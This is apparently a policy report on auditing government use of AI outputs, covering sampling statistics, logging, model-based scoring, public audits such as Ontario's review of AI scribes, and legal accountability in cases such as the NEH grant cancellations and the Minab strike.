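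Even a full account of the Minab strike could not show whether Maven makes strikes more or less accurate overall. That would require comparing error rates with and without it across many strikes. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence for the claim that Maven's AI has reduced harm or improved accuracy. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military can't know whether its tools help or hurt unless someone assesses the results afterwards.

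How much the inquiry can establish about Maven will depend on what the system stored. Investigators need the recommendation as it appeared at the time, the database entry behind it, and a log of what each officer opened. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 called for a similar record of target selection. Without these records, investigators would have to rely on interviews, and an officer who approved a target after a glance may not remember, or may not want to say, how little information was on the screen.

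## How are outputs audited, and what have audits found?

An output audit examines ordinary outputs, most of which nobody has complained about, whereas an inquiry like the one into the Minab strike works backwards from a known disaster. The method is slow but not complicated, yet public auditors have hardly used it. They have mostly examined how governments buy and oversee AI. The most detailed findings about outputs come from the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), which covers 20 medical note-taking systems, but these findings are based on only two recordings per system.

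### How to run an output audit

An office might use software to summarise 10,000 asylum interviews a year. Its auditors would define a material error in writing before looking at any summaries. A workable definition is an error that could lead a competent caseworker to decide differently or ask another question. A wrong date of detention would qualify, but a misspelled street name usually wouldn't. If auditors choose the definition after seeing the results, they may be tempted to excuse the most common errors.

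The auditors then draw a random sample, with extra cases from the riskiest groups. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 interviews describe torture or were in languages the software handles badly. A simple random sample of 600 would contain only about 60 of these, so the auditors draw 300 from the risky group and 300 from the other 9,000. They find errors in 30 of the risky summaries (10%) and 3 of the others (1%). Weighting each group by its real size gives an overall error rate of 1.9%. The unweighted rate, 33 out of 600 or 5.5%, is too high because the sample deliberately overrepresents risky cases.

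An office may not know in advance which cases are risky. An opinion piece in FedScoop describes a US agency where employees used Google Translate for somewhat sensitive material, and argues that even a basic evaluation would have shown which types of document needed human review. A small first audit can also identify those types and help the office choose what to sample next.

People who can read the source record then check each claim in the output against it and look for omissions. They should not know whether the caseworker approved the output, since that could sway them.

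Grading errors by severity can change how types of error compare. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), from the US Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), cites a 2025 study of AI-written clinical notes by Asgari and colleagues. The fabrication rate was 1.5%, and 44% of the fabrications were major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment. The software omitted 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, but only 17% of these omissions were major. Omissions were more than twice as common as fabrications, yet the rates of major errors were almost the same, at about 0.7% for fabrications and 0.6% for omissions.

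At least two auditors should score some of the same outputs independently. Suppose two auditors check the same 100 summaries, each fails 10, and they agree on 90 of the 100. They would have agreed on about 82 by chance, because both pass most summaries. The statistic Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved. Here it is (90 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Both auditors failed only 5 of the 15 summaries that at least one of them failed, so they need a clearer definition of a material error before anyone can rely on their count.

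Finally, the auditors follow some of the faulty outputs to the final decision. They check whether someone corrected the fault, whether the decision letter repeats it, and whether the decision would have been different without it. A second caseworker could test the last point by deciding the case from the full record, without seeing the summary or the first decision. The auditors should do the same for some accurate summaries, because caseworkers make wrong decisions from those too. Without this comparison, the auditors would blame the software for mistakes that staff make anyway.

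### How many outputs to check

If a share *p* of outputs is faulty, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no faulty ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who finds no errors in a random sample of 299 outputs can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because a tool with a 1% error rate would have a chance of just under 5% of producing such a sample (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05). For other low error rates, the sample needed for 95% confidence is about three divided by the error rate.

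Auditors miss errors too. If they notice only 80% of faulty outputs, a true error rate of 1% looks like 0.8%, so they need a larger sample to rule out a 1% rate.

| To show that errors are below | Auditors notice every fault | They notice 80% | They notice 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 |

The last column may be the realistic one for omissions, since the clinicians in an earlier study found only about half of them.

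All these figures assume that the auditors find no errors. If they find one, they need 473 outputs instead of 299 to support the 1% claim, even if they notice every error. Even a tool with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would produce 299 outputs without an error only 22% of the time. An office that expects a few errors should plan a larger sample from the start.

Home Office caseworkers needed about 72 minutes to review an interview transcript without a summary. At that pace, one auditor would need about 360 hours to check 299 summaries and nearly 3,600 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work, to check 2,995. Few offices could spare the staff time to prove an error rate as low as 0.1% for long interviews. A linguist who can check a text message in two minutes would need about 100 hours to check 2,995 of them.

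The result also applies only to the mix of cases in the sample. If a dialect makes up 1% of an agency's translations, a random sample of 299 will contain about three from that dialect, and three correct translations are almost no evidence that the dialect is translated accurately in general.

### What the logs must contain

Auditors can do none of this unless the office has kept the right records.

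| Record | Why an auditor needs it |
| --- | --- |
| Source record | To check what the output should have contained |
| Prompt | To see whether the user's instructions caused the error |
| Model version and settings | To group outputs from the same tool, since a new version needs a new sample |
| Original output | To score the software's own work |
| Edits | To see which faults reviewers caught or introduced |
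| Approver and time of approval | To trace who relied on the text and how long they had it |

Many offices would probably keep only the source record and the edited final text, which makes the software look better than it is. Suppose it drafts 1,000 summaries and 60 are faulty. Staff correct 45 of these and file the other 15 uncorrected, and claimants later complain about three. An office that counts complaints will report an error rate of 0.3%. An auditor who samples the filed summaries will find 1.5%, and only an auditor who samples the original drafts will find 6%.

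Claimants currently face a 1.5% risk, but that figure depends on staff having time to correct the drafts. If their workload doubles, the rate in the files could rise towards 6% without any change in the software. Hopkins therefore wants offices to log every substantive correction as a near miss, as airlines do with incidents that almost became accidents. If offices logged only that someone used AI, an auditor still couldn't tell which words came from the machine.

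Privacy rules can make audits harder. Ontario's approved chatbot, Microsoft Copilot Chat, protects confidential data partly by deleting prompts and responses from the chat history after a certain time. This is sensible, but it also destroys an auditor's evidence unless staff save the draft in the case file.

Logs also don't help auditors check outputs from tools that the office doesn't control. Between April and August 2025, popular websites other than Copilot accounted for 94% of generative AI use by Ontario's public servants, according to the Auditor General of Ontario. The government could see which sites staff visited but not what they did there. A sample from Copilot's logs would have missed nearly all of the staff's generative AI use, though some of that use may have had nothing to do with official work.

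### Can another model do the scoring?

Because human checking is slow, offices will want a second model to score outputs. Recent evidence suggests that this works better for comparing tools than for deciding whether a particular output is wrong.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares the scores of two models, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3.5, with expert ratings of 320 summaries. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.8, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions. Neither model reached 0.67 on any criterion. On consistency with the source, the two models reached 0.64 and 0.53. On relevance, the criterion closest to whether a summary leaves out important content, they reached 0.48 and 0.52.

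On fluency, both models agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. Untrained human raters also did badly. Badly worded instructions can spoil thousands of scores at once, and the instructions here may have contributed to the poor results, because they called for text without formatting problems when every summary was in lower case.

Legal text may be harder still. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models judged whether selected passages explained the outcome of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Their agreement with a legal expert was mostly fair at best (kappa between 0.2 and 0.4), and even those figures are unreliable because the study used only 30 documents. The expert's judgements were stable, but the models often disagreed with one another about the same document.

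*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) provides the best evidence for automated scoring. Five models scored summaries written by people and by the models themselves, and all five consistently rated the human summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness, as human evaluators had. This result is reassuring because the models might have favoured their own summaries.

The two sets of results are compatible. A judge that makes many mistakes on individual summaries can still identify which of two writers is better on average, because many of its mistakes cancel out over hundreds of summaries. An auditor who needs to know how many claimants got a faulty summary can't rely on that. Some mistakes also all go in the same direction and so don't cancel out, which may be why automatic scoring ranked a very poor Egyptian Arabic system first in the 2025 translation contest.

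Omissions remain a weak point in audits. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) tests whether models can detect fabrications and finer errors in summaries of conversations, but it excludes one category, "missed conversation", from the model tests as too harsh and unrealistic. In a summary of an asylum interview, a missing part of the conversation is one of the errors an auditor would most want to find.

The judges in these studies were not all the strongest models available, and newer ones may well agree with experts more often. An office can test this by having a model flag outputs it judges faulty and having people check samples of both the flagged and unflagged outputs. Suppose a model flags 500 of 10,000 translations. Linguists check 200 of the flagged translations and find that 100 are faulty, which suggests about 250 faulty translations among the 500. They also check 300 of the other 9,500 and find six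 faulty, which suggests about 190 more. The estimated error rate is 4.4%, whereas someone who looked only at the flagged translations would have estimated 2.5%. The figure of 190 is rough because it is based on six errors, but it is much better than assuming that the unflagged translations have none.

### Ontario's audit of medical note-taking software

Ontario's auditors examined the purchase of AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft a note for the patient's record. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had sent every bidder the same two simulated recordings. Suppliers returned the notes their software produced, and medical professionals compared the notes with the recordings. The auditors then reviewed the evaluators' comments on the 20 approved suppliers.

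| Fault | Systems (of 20) |
| --- | --- |
| Fabricated content, such as a referral for therapy or "no masses found" | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key details about mental health in at least one test | 17 |
| Missed them in both tests | 6 |

Every system made at least one kind of mistake. The figures count systems, not notes, so 9 out of 20 doesn't mean 45% of notes contained fabrications. For mental health, 11 systems failed once and 6 failed twice, so 23 of the 40 notes had failures.

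Two recordings are far too few to show that a system is safe. By the same formula, two perfect notes would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 78% of a system's notes were faulty. The suppliers also generated the notes on their own premises, with nobody watching. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the auditors warned that a supplier could have processed a recording several times. If a system fails on half its attempts, picking the best of five would produce a clean note 97% of the time.

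The more damaging finding is that these mistakes had little effect on the result. Accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, or about 4%, while a supplier's presence in Ontario was worth 30%. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a supplier could score zero on it and still be approved. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but rejected the auditors' advice to give accuracy, security and bias more weight.

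Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the tests used 2024-era systems, that better ones have since appeared, and that the audit covers the purchase rather than current use. He is right that the results shouldn't be treated as today's error rates. But a scoring scheme that lets a supplier qualify despite failing on accuracy is bad however good the latest models are.

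Falk's other argument was that every serious user expects a clinician to review the notes. Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for government procurement, also said that practitioners will always do so before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). The province had issued guidelines on reviewing notes, but the software did not require doctors to confirm that they had. Doctors have an advantage over asylum caseworkers who read someone else's interview, because the doctors were in the room, but that advantage probably fades if they check the notes at the end of a long day. Supply Ontario has agreed to explore whether future contracts can make confirmation mandatory.

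### American, British and European audits

VA OIG found that VA had no way to identify which medical records AI had helped to write. VA staff use two general chatbots, VA GPT and Copilot Chat, for clinical work. Inspectors looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another and found that 79 were clinical, mostly for drafting notes.

The inspectors also searched a safety reporting system that receives about 180,000 reports a year and found no mention of AI. This is almost no evidence that the chatbots are safe, because the system had no category for AI. The department's patient safety lead on AI said staff might file an incident under what happened to the patient without identifying the software's role.

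VA had classified its AI scribe as a high-impact use, which made it subject to testing and monitoring. It had not classified the chatbots that way, although staff used them for similar work. Officials compared the chatbots to search engines, but VA OIG rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chatbot writes new text that can end up in a medical record. VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already warned of this risk in January. VA accepted the final recommendations, one only in principle, and set an April 2027 target for completing them. Clinicians can presumably keep using the chatbots until then.

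When the inspectors used Copilot themselves, they used standard prompts that colleagues had reviewed, confirmed that the output matched the source material, and cited only the originals. This is good practice, but they did not publish how many errors they corrected. Publishing that count would have provided a small but useful audit.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has a similar rule for its own work. Its AI strategy requires staff to review AI-generated content before using it in an audit, and to ground it in sources that others can verify. GAO has also looked at AI in other agencies. GAO (2026) noted in March that the US tax agency increasingly uses AI to answer taxpayers' questions and help choose which organisations to audit. Officials at four agencies, including the Pentagon and VA, told GAO that they weren't ready to share lessons from buying AI because their policies didn't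 require them to collect any. One agency could therefore discover that its contract lacks a useful testing requirement, and another could still sign a similar one.

Britain's main recent contribution is the National Audit Office (NAO)'s *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), which suggests questions for the committees that oversee risk in public bodies, such as whether a tool has a properly funded testing regime and whether the organisation has documented principles on traceability. None of the questions is directly about measured error rates. The guide is more direct about productivity, warning that a few minutes saved on many tasks rarely add up to large savings for the organisation. *The NAO's AI Strategy* also promises independent assurance over public bodies' use of AI.

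Twelve national audit institutions compared governments' readiness for AI in EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), using more than 92 questions on subjects such as budgets, staff and language software. They found that governments do not consistently monitor their AI projects, and that the measures they use often focus on efficiency. Most of the countries are developing software for their own languages, usually with outside suppliers, so the auditors recommended making clear who is responsible for monitoring and updating it. Auditors can use a questionnaire to check whether a government has assigned that responsibility, but not to check the quality of the software's output, such as translations into Latvian.

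No public auditor seems to have published an audit that drew a random sample of outputs from real use, compared them with their sources and traced how errors affected decisions. The Home Office's review of 203 live asylum summaries comes closer than most, but the department carried it out itself, and the published figures don't show what happened to the claimants.

### What classification hides

The most relevant American work may be secret. In August 2023 the Pentagon's inspector general completed its *Evaluation of DoD Intelligence Agencies' Use of Human Language Technology*, but the public can see little more than the title. Human language technology usually means software that transcribes, translates or searches speech and text, so the evaluation could contain the error rates that outsiders lack, though it may not.

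In June 2026 the same office, now also called DoW OIG, announced a *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). It covers open recommendations from five earlier evaluations, including the one on language technology. At least one recommendation from 2023 was apparently still open almost three years later, but outsiders can't tell whether it concerns bad translations or missing paperwork.

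DoW OIG has also withheld its *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, issued on 10 February 2026, 18 days before the Minab strike. The office offers no redacted version, though people can file a freedom of information request. The public listing shows one open recommendation, with its text withheld.

Yet the inspector general of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs part of Maven, published a summary of the same evaluation. NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) reports significant progress in integrating Maven into the agency's work, but no formal process for prioritising and standardising its AI capabilities. It recommends creating a documented process with milestones. The summary gives no accuracy figures. The evaluation's stated aim was to assess how well the agency had integrated and fielded Maven, so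 the evaluators may never have measured how often Maven's outputs were wrong.

The Pentagon's public work on AI does not substitute for auditing outputs. A November 2024 evaluation of its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office covered only strategy and policy, and the Department of War's inspector general said it would consider examining the office's AI products later.

Some of this secrecy is necessary, but the NGA summary shows that inspectors can publish some findings from a classified evaluation. They could probably also disclose how many outputs they checked, who checked them and whether the error rate was within the agency's own limit, without naming a language or a target.

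## Who is held responsible when a decision rests on a wrong output?

The office that acts on a wrong output is responsible for the decision, and blaming the software is no defence. But the office usually only has to cancel the decision or correct the document. The individuals involved seldom face a penalty, and the people they harmed may wait a year or more for a remedy. Responsibility is harder to enforce in war, because the most serious crimes require intent or something close to it, and an officer who honestly believed a faulty briefing may have had neither.

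### The cancelled humanities grants

The most detailed ruling on the subject is probably *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026). In it, a federal judge in New York struck down the US government's April 2025 cancellation of more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, had awarded them to scholars, museums, archives and other bodies.

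Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) first rated each grant for its connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and to two other subjects that President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's office, then took over. Neither had experience managing grants or judging work in the humanities.

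One of them, Justin Fox, looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. Fox never defined DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of ancient Roman laws and the preservation of old Boston Pops recordings. It also answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, but no for a programme for veterans in West Texas. DOGE labelled 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI.

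Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the descriptions in the spreadsheet, the size of each grant and how much money was left. They did not read the applications, the assessments by NEH's reviewers or the projects' websites. Fox copied ChatGPT's reasons word for word into the lists of grants to cancel, and the government could not name one grant he kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

Nobody had told NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, that ChatGPT wrote the reasons, but he saw that some of them showed no connection to DEI and asked DOGE to spare those grants. Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and DOGE sent the cancellation letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. His review caught some of the errors, but he had no real power to stop the cancellations.

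The lawsuit revealed ChatGPT's role. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the full record of the decision, and none mentioned ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered the government to supply the rest, it produced about 3,700 more documents, including the prompts and spreadsheets. Until then, the grantees had little more than a form letter about the agency's changed priorities.

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds:

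- **Legal authority:** Congress gave control of the grants to NEH's chair, and DOGE had no power to cancel them.
- **Free speech:** The government cancelled grants because it associated them with DEI views or with the Biden administration.
- **Equal protection:** It used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants. In hundreds of cases, ChatGPT's stated reason rested on such a characteristic alone.

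The government argued that ChatGPT, not the government, had sorted the grants by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", and held that AI classifications become the government's own once officials adopt them.

The ruling settles who is responsible, at least in that court, but it does not create a duty to check outputs. None of the three grounds depends on ChatGPT having been wrong. McMahon wrote that it did not matter whether a DEI label was correct, so a perfectly accurate classifier would have led to the same result. The grantees also claimed that the government had acted arbitrarily by not considering each grant individually, which is much closer to a complaint about failing to check outputs. McMahon did not decide that claim, because the other grounds were enough and recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear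 it.

*When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, by the law firm Sidley, warns companies that human involvement may offer only limited protection if the review is superficial. That is sensible advice, but McMahon criticised the lack of review mainly to answer the government's excuse, not as a separate ground for her decision. Sidley's warning that prompts and outputs can become evidence is better supported, since McMahon relied on them heavily to reconstruct what had happened.

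The government must withdraw the cancellation letters and notify every affected grantee, and it may not cancel the grants again on the same grounds. The order does not require immediate payment, and grantees who want to enforce payment may need a separate case in the Court of Federal Claims. Some of the harm was probably beyond repair by the time of the order. One scholar had lost a fellowship that depended on NEH money, and others had taken leave from their jobs to do the funded work. The ruling imposes no personal penalty on Fox or Cavanaugh, whom the grantees sued only in their official roles.

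The government had 60 days to appeal. Its best argument would probably be that the whole dispute belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, because the Supreme Court's 2025 emergency orders in other grant cases supported that view.

### Invented sources in official documents

A false citation is easier to expose than a bad reason because anyone can look it up. The news outlet Rest of World describes five cases from 2025 and 2026. In each, nobody seems to have checked every reference against its source before publication.

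| Document | Fault | Who exposed it | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | At least 6 of 67 sources invented | A civil rights group and journalists | The minister withdrew it after 17 days |
| Deloitte's report for Australia's employment department | Invented references and quotations | Academics and a newspaper | Correction and partial refund |
| Deloitte's health report for Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada | Invented references | A news outlet | Correction and new terms for suppliers |
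| US government report on children's health | Nonexistent studies, and wrong conclusions from real ones | Journalists | Correction within hours |
| Threat reports by the EU's cybersecurity agency | 26 of 492 footnotes wrong in one report | University researchers | The agency admitted the fault |

Outsiders were able to expose all five because the documents were public. Nobody outside the Home Office can check its asylum summaries this way, so the lack of a similar scandal there is only weak evidence that the summaries are sound.

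Solly Malatsi, the South African minister, promised "consequence management" for those who had drafted the policy and checked its quality. The White House played down the American errors as "formatting issues", though they included citations of studies that did not exist. Newfoundland and Labrador responded more usefully by requiring suppliers to disclose all intended uses of AI. The government may assess the risks before or after it awards a contract. Somebody must still check the references, but with disclosure the client knows that this is necessary.

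In October 2025, officials in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. They relied on a West Midlands Police report that mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, which had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force had not used AI, then admitted in January 2026 that the false match came from Microsoft Copilot. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired that month. An official review found that the force had also favoured evidence for a ban.

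In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out false quotations and other errors. The judges later explained that an intern had used ChatGPT for one order and a law clerk had used Perplexity for the other, and that both drafts had gone out without the usual review. Lawyers who file fabricated citations often pay fines, but neither judge appears to have faced a formal penalty.

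### What an official has to consider

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court held that the person who makes a decision must consider the evidence, although competent assistants may sift and analyse it first. By that reasoning, an AI summary is not unlawful in itself, but an official can't let it replace the evidence. It is unclear whether courts would treat software as a competent assistant.

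It is often hard to prove that an official ignored the evidence. When the *Morgan* case returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the justices said that courts should not normally question officials about how they reached a decision. Judges therefore rely mainly on the written record to decide whether the agency examined the relevant data and gave a satisfactory explanation. They look beyond the record if there is strong evidence of bad faith or, as in the NEH case, if the record is clearly incomplete. If an official refuses a benefit after glancing at a faulty summary and then writes a plausible letter, the claimant may have no evidence to show a court unless the office kept the summary.

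English law has similar tests. A decision-maker must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed for the decision, which lawyers call the *Tameside* duty after a 1976 case. A minister who decides from civil servants' briefings need not read everything, but a court can find the decision unlawful if the briefing omits something the law required the minister to consider. The same reasoning probably applies when software writes the briefing.

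A mistake of fact can also invalidate a decision. Under a 2004 Court of Appeal ruling, *E v Home Secretary*, the claimant normally has to show four things:

1. The decision-maker was mistaken about an existing fact.
2. The true fact is uncontentious and objectively verifiable.
3. Neither the claimant nor her advisers caused the mistake.
4. The mistake played a material part in the reasoning.

In the earlier example, software left a woman's 2019 detention out of her asylum summary, and a later caseworker decided she had invented it. If the refusal letter said she had never mentioned it before, she could probably meet all four conditions, because the interview transcript would prove she had. The conditions would be much harder to meet if the letter only called her account "not credible".

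### The legal opinion on UK asylum tools

Open Rights Group commissioned a joint legal opinion that applies these principles to the Home Office's interview summaries and policy search. The lawyers argue that the Home Office has to know how accurate the tools are, whether they discriminate, how they affect decisions, and whether something else could save the same time. They do not argue that the Home Office may never use such tools, but they think the *Tameside* duty is especially demanding here because the stakes are high.

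The lawyers also argue that if a caseworker relies on a summary at the expense of the transcript, and the summary leaves out something important, the caseworker may fail to consider relevant evidence or may decide on a material mistake of fact. Many claimants say they would face torture if they returned home. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a rigorous assessment of that risk, and the lawyers think an assessment based on error-prone tools without proper safeguards would probably fall short.

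They also argue that fairness entitles claimants to know that the Home Office is using AI and how, and to see the output. They think withholding this is likely to be unlawful. This looks like their strongest argument, because it doesn't depend on proving that a particular summary was wrong. The Home Office could also fix the problem easily by sending the claimant the summary along with the transcript.

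The opinion is less convincing on data protection. It treats an inaccurate summary of personal data as a breach, but the law emphasises taking reasonable steps to correct inaccurate data, so a single error would not necessarily be a breach. A claimant can use the same law to request her summary, but she would first have to suspect that it existed, and an exemption for immigration control may allow the Home Office to withhold it.

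The lawyers also assess the tools against the government's AI Playbook. They complain that the Home Office has not published an equality assessment, a data protection assessment or the prompt used to generate the summaries. The Playbook is only guidance, but they expect it to influence how courts apply the existing law.

The Home Office still says that caseworkers make every decision and must read all the evidence. That partly answers the lawyers' complaint that they could find no clear guidance requiring caseworkers to read it all, but a court would also want to know what the caseworker had considered in the case before it. A faulty summary will seldom make a decision unlawful if caseworkers read every transcript carefully, but the lawyers' argument becomes very strong if many of them skip pages. Much of the legal dispute therefore depends on how thoroughly caseworkers read the transcripts,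 which the pilot did not establish and nobody has published.

No court seems to have ruled on the tools yet. Most refused claimants who can appeal would go to a tribunal, which considers the asylum claim afresh and can reverse the refusal without asking what the software wrote. This helps the claimant, but the tribunal can reverse a refusal based on a bad summary without anyone learning that the summary was bad.

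### When a contractor supplied the text

A government that hires a contractor to write a report or build a translation tool remains responsible for its own decisions. It can try to recover money from the contractor, as Australia did from Deloitte. A person harmed by the decision usually has no contract with the supplier, so she would need another basis for a claim against it, such as negligence.

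Suppliers to the US military have an additional defence. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a contractor can avoid liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew about but the government did not.

Suppose a translation tool often drops the word "not" in one dialect. If the supplier disclosed this before the Pentagon approved the design, it would have a fairly good defence under *Boyle*. It would probably lose that defence if it hid its test results, and it could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act if it knowingly deceived the government to get paid. The *Boyle* defence fits purpose-built equipment best, so a general commercial chatbot probably would not qualify.

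### Commanders and war crimes

A commander who approves a strike is responsible for that decision even if software wrote the briefing, but a terrible mistake is not necessarily a crime. Bo (2026) explains in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* that an attack on civilians is a war crime only if it is wilful or indiscriminate. Failing to take feasible precautions breaks the law of war but is not in itself a war crime, though a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness.

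Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that the failures at Minab were so obvious that it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. That is probably too strong. If officers believed the database, they did not intend to hit a school, and carelessness alone does not show that they accepted the risk. A prosecutor would want evidence that somebody suspected the record was out of date and went ahead anyway. Bo was also writing in March, when only preliminary findings had emerged.

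More usefully, she says that targeting platforms let planners choose which data to use and can flag old data, so failing to configure them properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. Later reports suggest that Central Command strengthened Maven's checks on old intelligence only after the strike, so it is unclear which warnings officers could have switched on in February. If a warning was available and somebody turned it off, that person's responsibility would be much easier to establish.

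The doctrine of *command responsibility* makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable if he knew or should have known that his forces were committing crimes or about to commit them, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Software can't commit a crime, and an analyst who honestly passes on a bad translation hasn't committed one. So in many cases involving a wrong output, there is no crime by a subordinate for which the commander could be liable.

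### False statements and neglect of duty

Lesser offences in US military law fit these cases better. Article 107 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes false official statements, but only if the person knew the statement was false and intended to deceive. An officer who repeats a fabricated sentence in good faith is therefore not guilty, but she could be if she certifies that she compared a translation with the original when she knows she didn't.

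Article 92 covers dereliction of duty, which can result from neglect alone. The prosecutor still has to identify a duty that the officer knew or should have known about. The Marine Corps' instruction to "distrust and verify" outputs is probably too vague to be a good basis for a charge. A rule requiring a named linguist to check every translation used for a strike would be a much better basis.

### What a state owes

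A state is responsible for violations of the law of war by its armed forces, even if nobody can identify a guilty individual. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which binds the United States, requires a state to pay compensation for such violations if the case demands it. State responsibility suits errors that build up across several offices, because the victims don't have to show whether the database, the software or the commander contributed most to the error.

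The duty is hard to enforce. Iran can't normally take the United States to an international court without American consent, and US courts rarely hear claims over combat. Payment therefore depends largely on politics. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States paid $28 million for the damage to the building and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others over the bombing, but the Pentagon disciplined nobody for the mistaken Kabul strike in 2021.

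### Blaming the junior reviewer

Critics of human review worry that it mainly provides somebody to blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the reviewer takes the blame and protects the organisation, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

Suppose an analyst has to approve 300 machine translations in an eight-hour shift, from a language she can't read. She has 96 seconds for each, but she would miss most mistranslations even if she had an hour. When a mistranslation leads to a strike on the wrong building, hers is the only name on the approval. She should have a good defence to a charge of dereliction, since she was unable to do the check rather than careless. But a reprimand or a lost promotion requires less proof than a conviction and can still end her career.

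The objection is a strong argument against assigning people checks they can't perform, but a weaker one against naming reviewers at all. A reviewer who had the original, could understand its language and had enough time should be held responsible for not checking it. In the analyst's case, the people who set the quota and assigned no linguist had far more control over the result than she did.

The NEH ruling is somewhat encouraging. McDonald's name was on the letters, but McMahon looked at who had chosen the tool, written the prompt and overruled his objections. She could do so because the court had thousands of documents and sworn testimony from the people in charge. An internal inquiry in a classified unit may have only a log of approvals. If the log includes the analyst's name but not her workload or orders, she is likely to get the blame.

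## Who should check what, and how strictly?

Reviewers can fairly be held responsible for a wrong output only if they could have caught the mistake and stopped the decision. Few of the people who now check outputs can do both. Outputs that could cause serious, irreversible harm should get the strictest checks, while most routine text needs very little checking.

### How the possible checkers compare

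A good checker knows enough to spot errors, has time to look for them, doesn't depend on whoever wants the decision made, and can stop the decision. None of the ten candidates below meets all four requirements.

| Checker | Knowledge | Time | Independence | Power to stop a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | Knows the case, but may not read the source language | Minutes | Low | High at their own step |
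| Second reader | Knows the case less well | Minutes | Moderate | Only if the office requires a second signature |
| Linguist or lawyer | Knows the language or the law, rarely both | Hours | Moderate | Usually advises |
| Independent test office | Knows the tool's average performance | Months | High | Can warn against a tool, not a decision |
| Auditor | Knows a sample of past outputs | Months | High | None |
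| Court | Knows what the parties disclose | Months or years | High | Can cancel a civil decision, but rarely sees a strike |
| Legislature | Knows what officials report | Months or years | Varies with party | Can change laws and budgets |
| Supplier | Knows the model, but may not see its use | Before the sale | Low | Can refuse to sell |
| Another model | Knows the text it receives | Seconds | Doubtful | None, unless a warning halts the process |
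| Person affected | Knows what really happened | Days, if told | High, but has a stake | Can appeal a civil decision |

The user and the second reader have the best chance to prevent harm, but if both read the same English translation, they will miss the same mistranslation. A linguist would notice that the translation of the message about the trucks had dropped the word "might". But she may not know whether the law allows an attack on the dairy, so a strike may also need a lawyer's review.

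An opponent can be a better checker than a colleague. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back* describes *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which AI-generated transcripts carried the name and signature of a real transcriber who had never certified them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript and found 39 discrepancies. They had a motive to look for errors and something better to compare the text with. An asylum claimant has both too, but she can check the summary only if the Home Office shows it to her.

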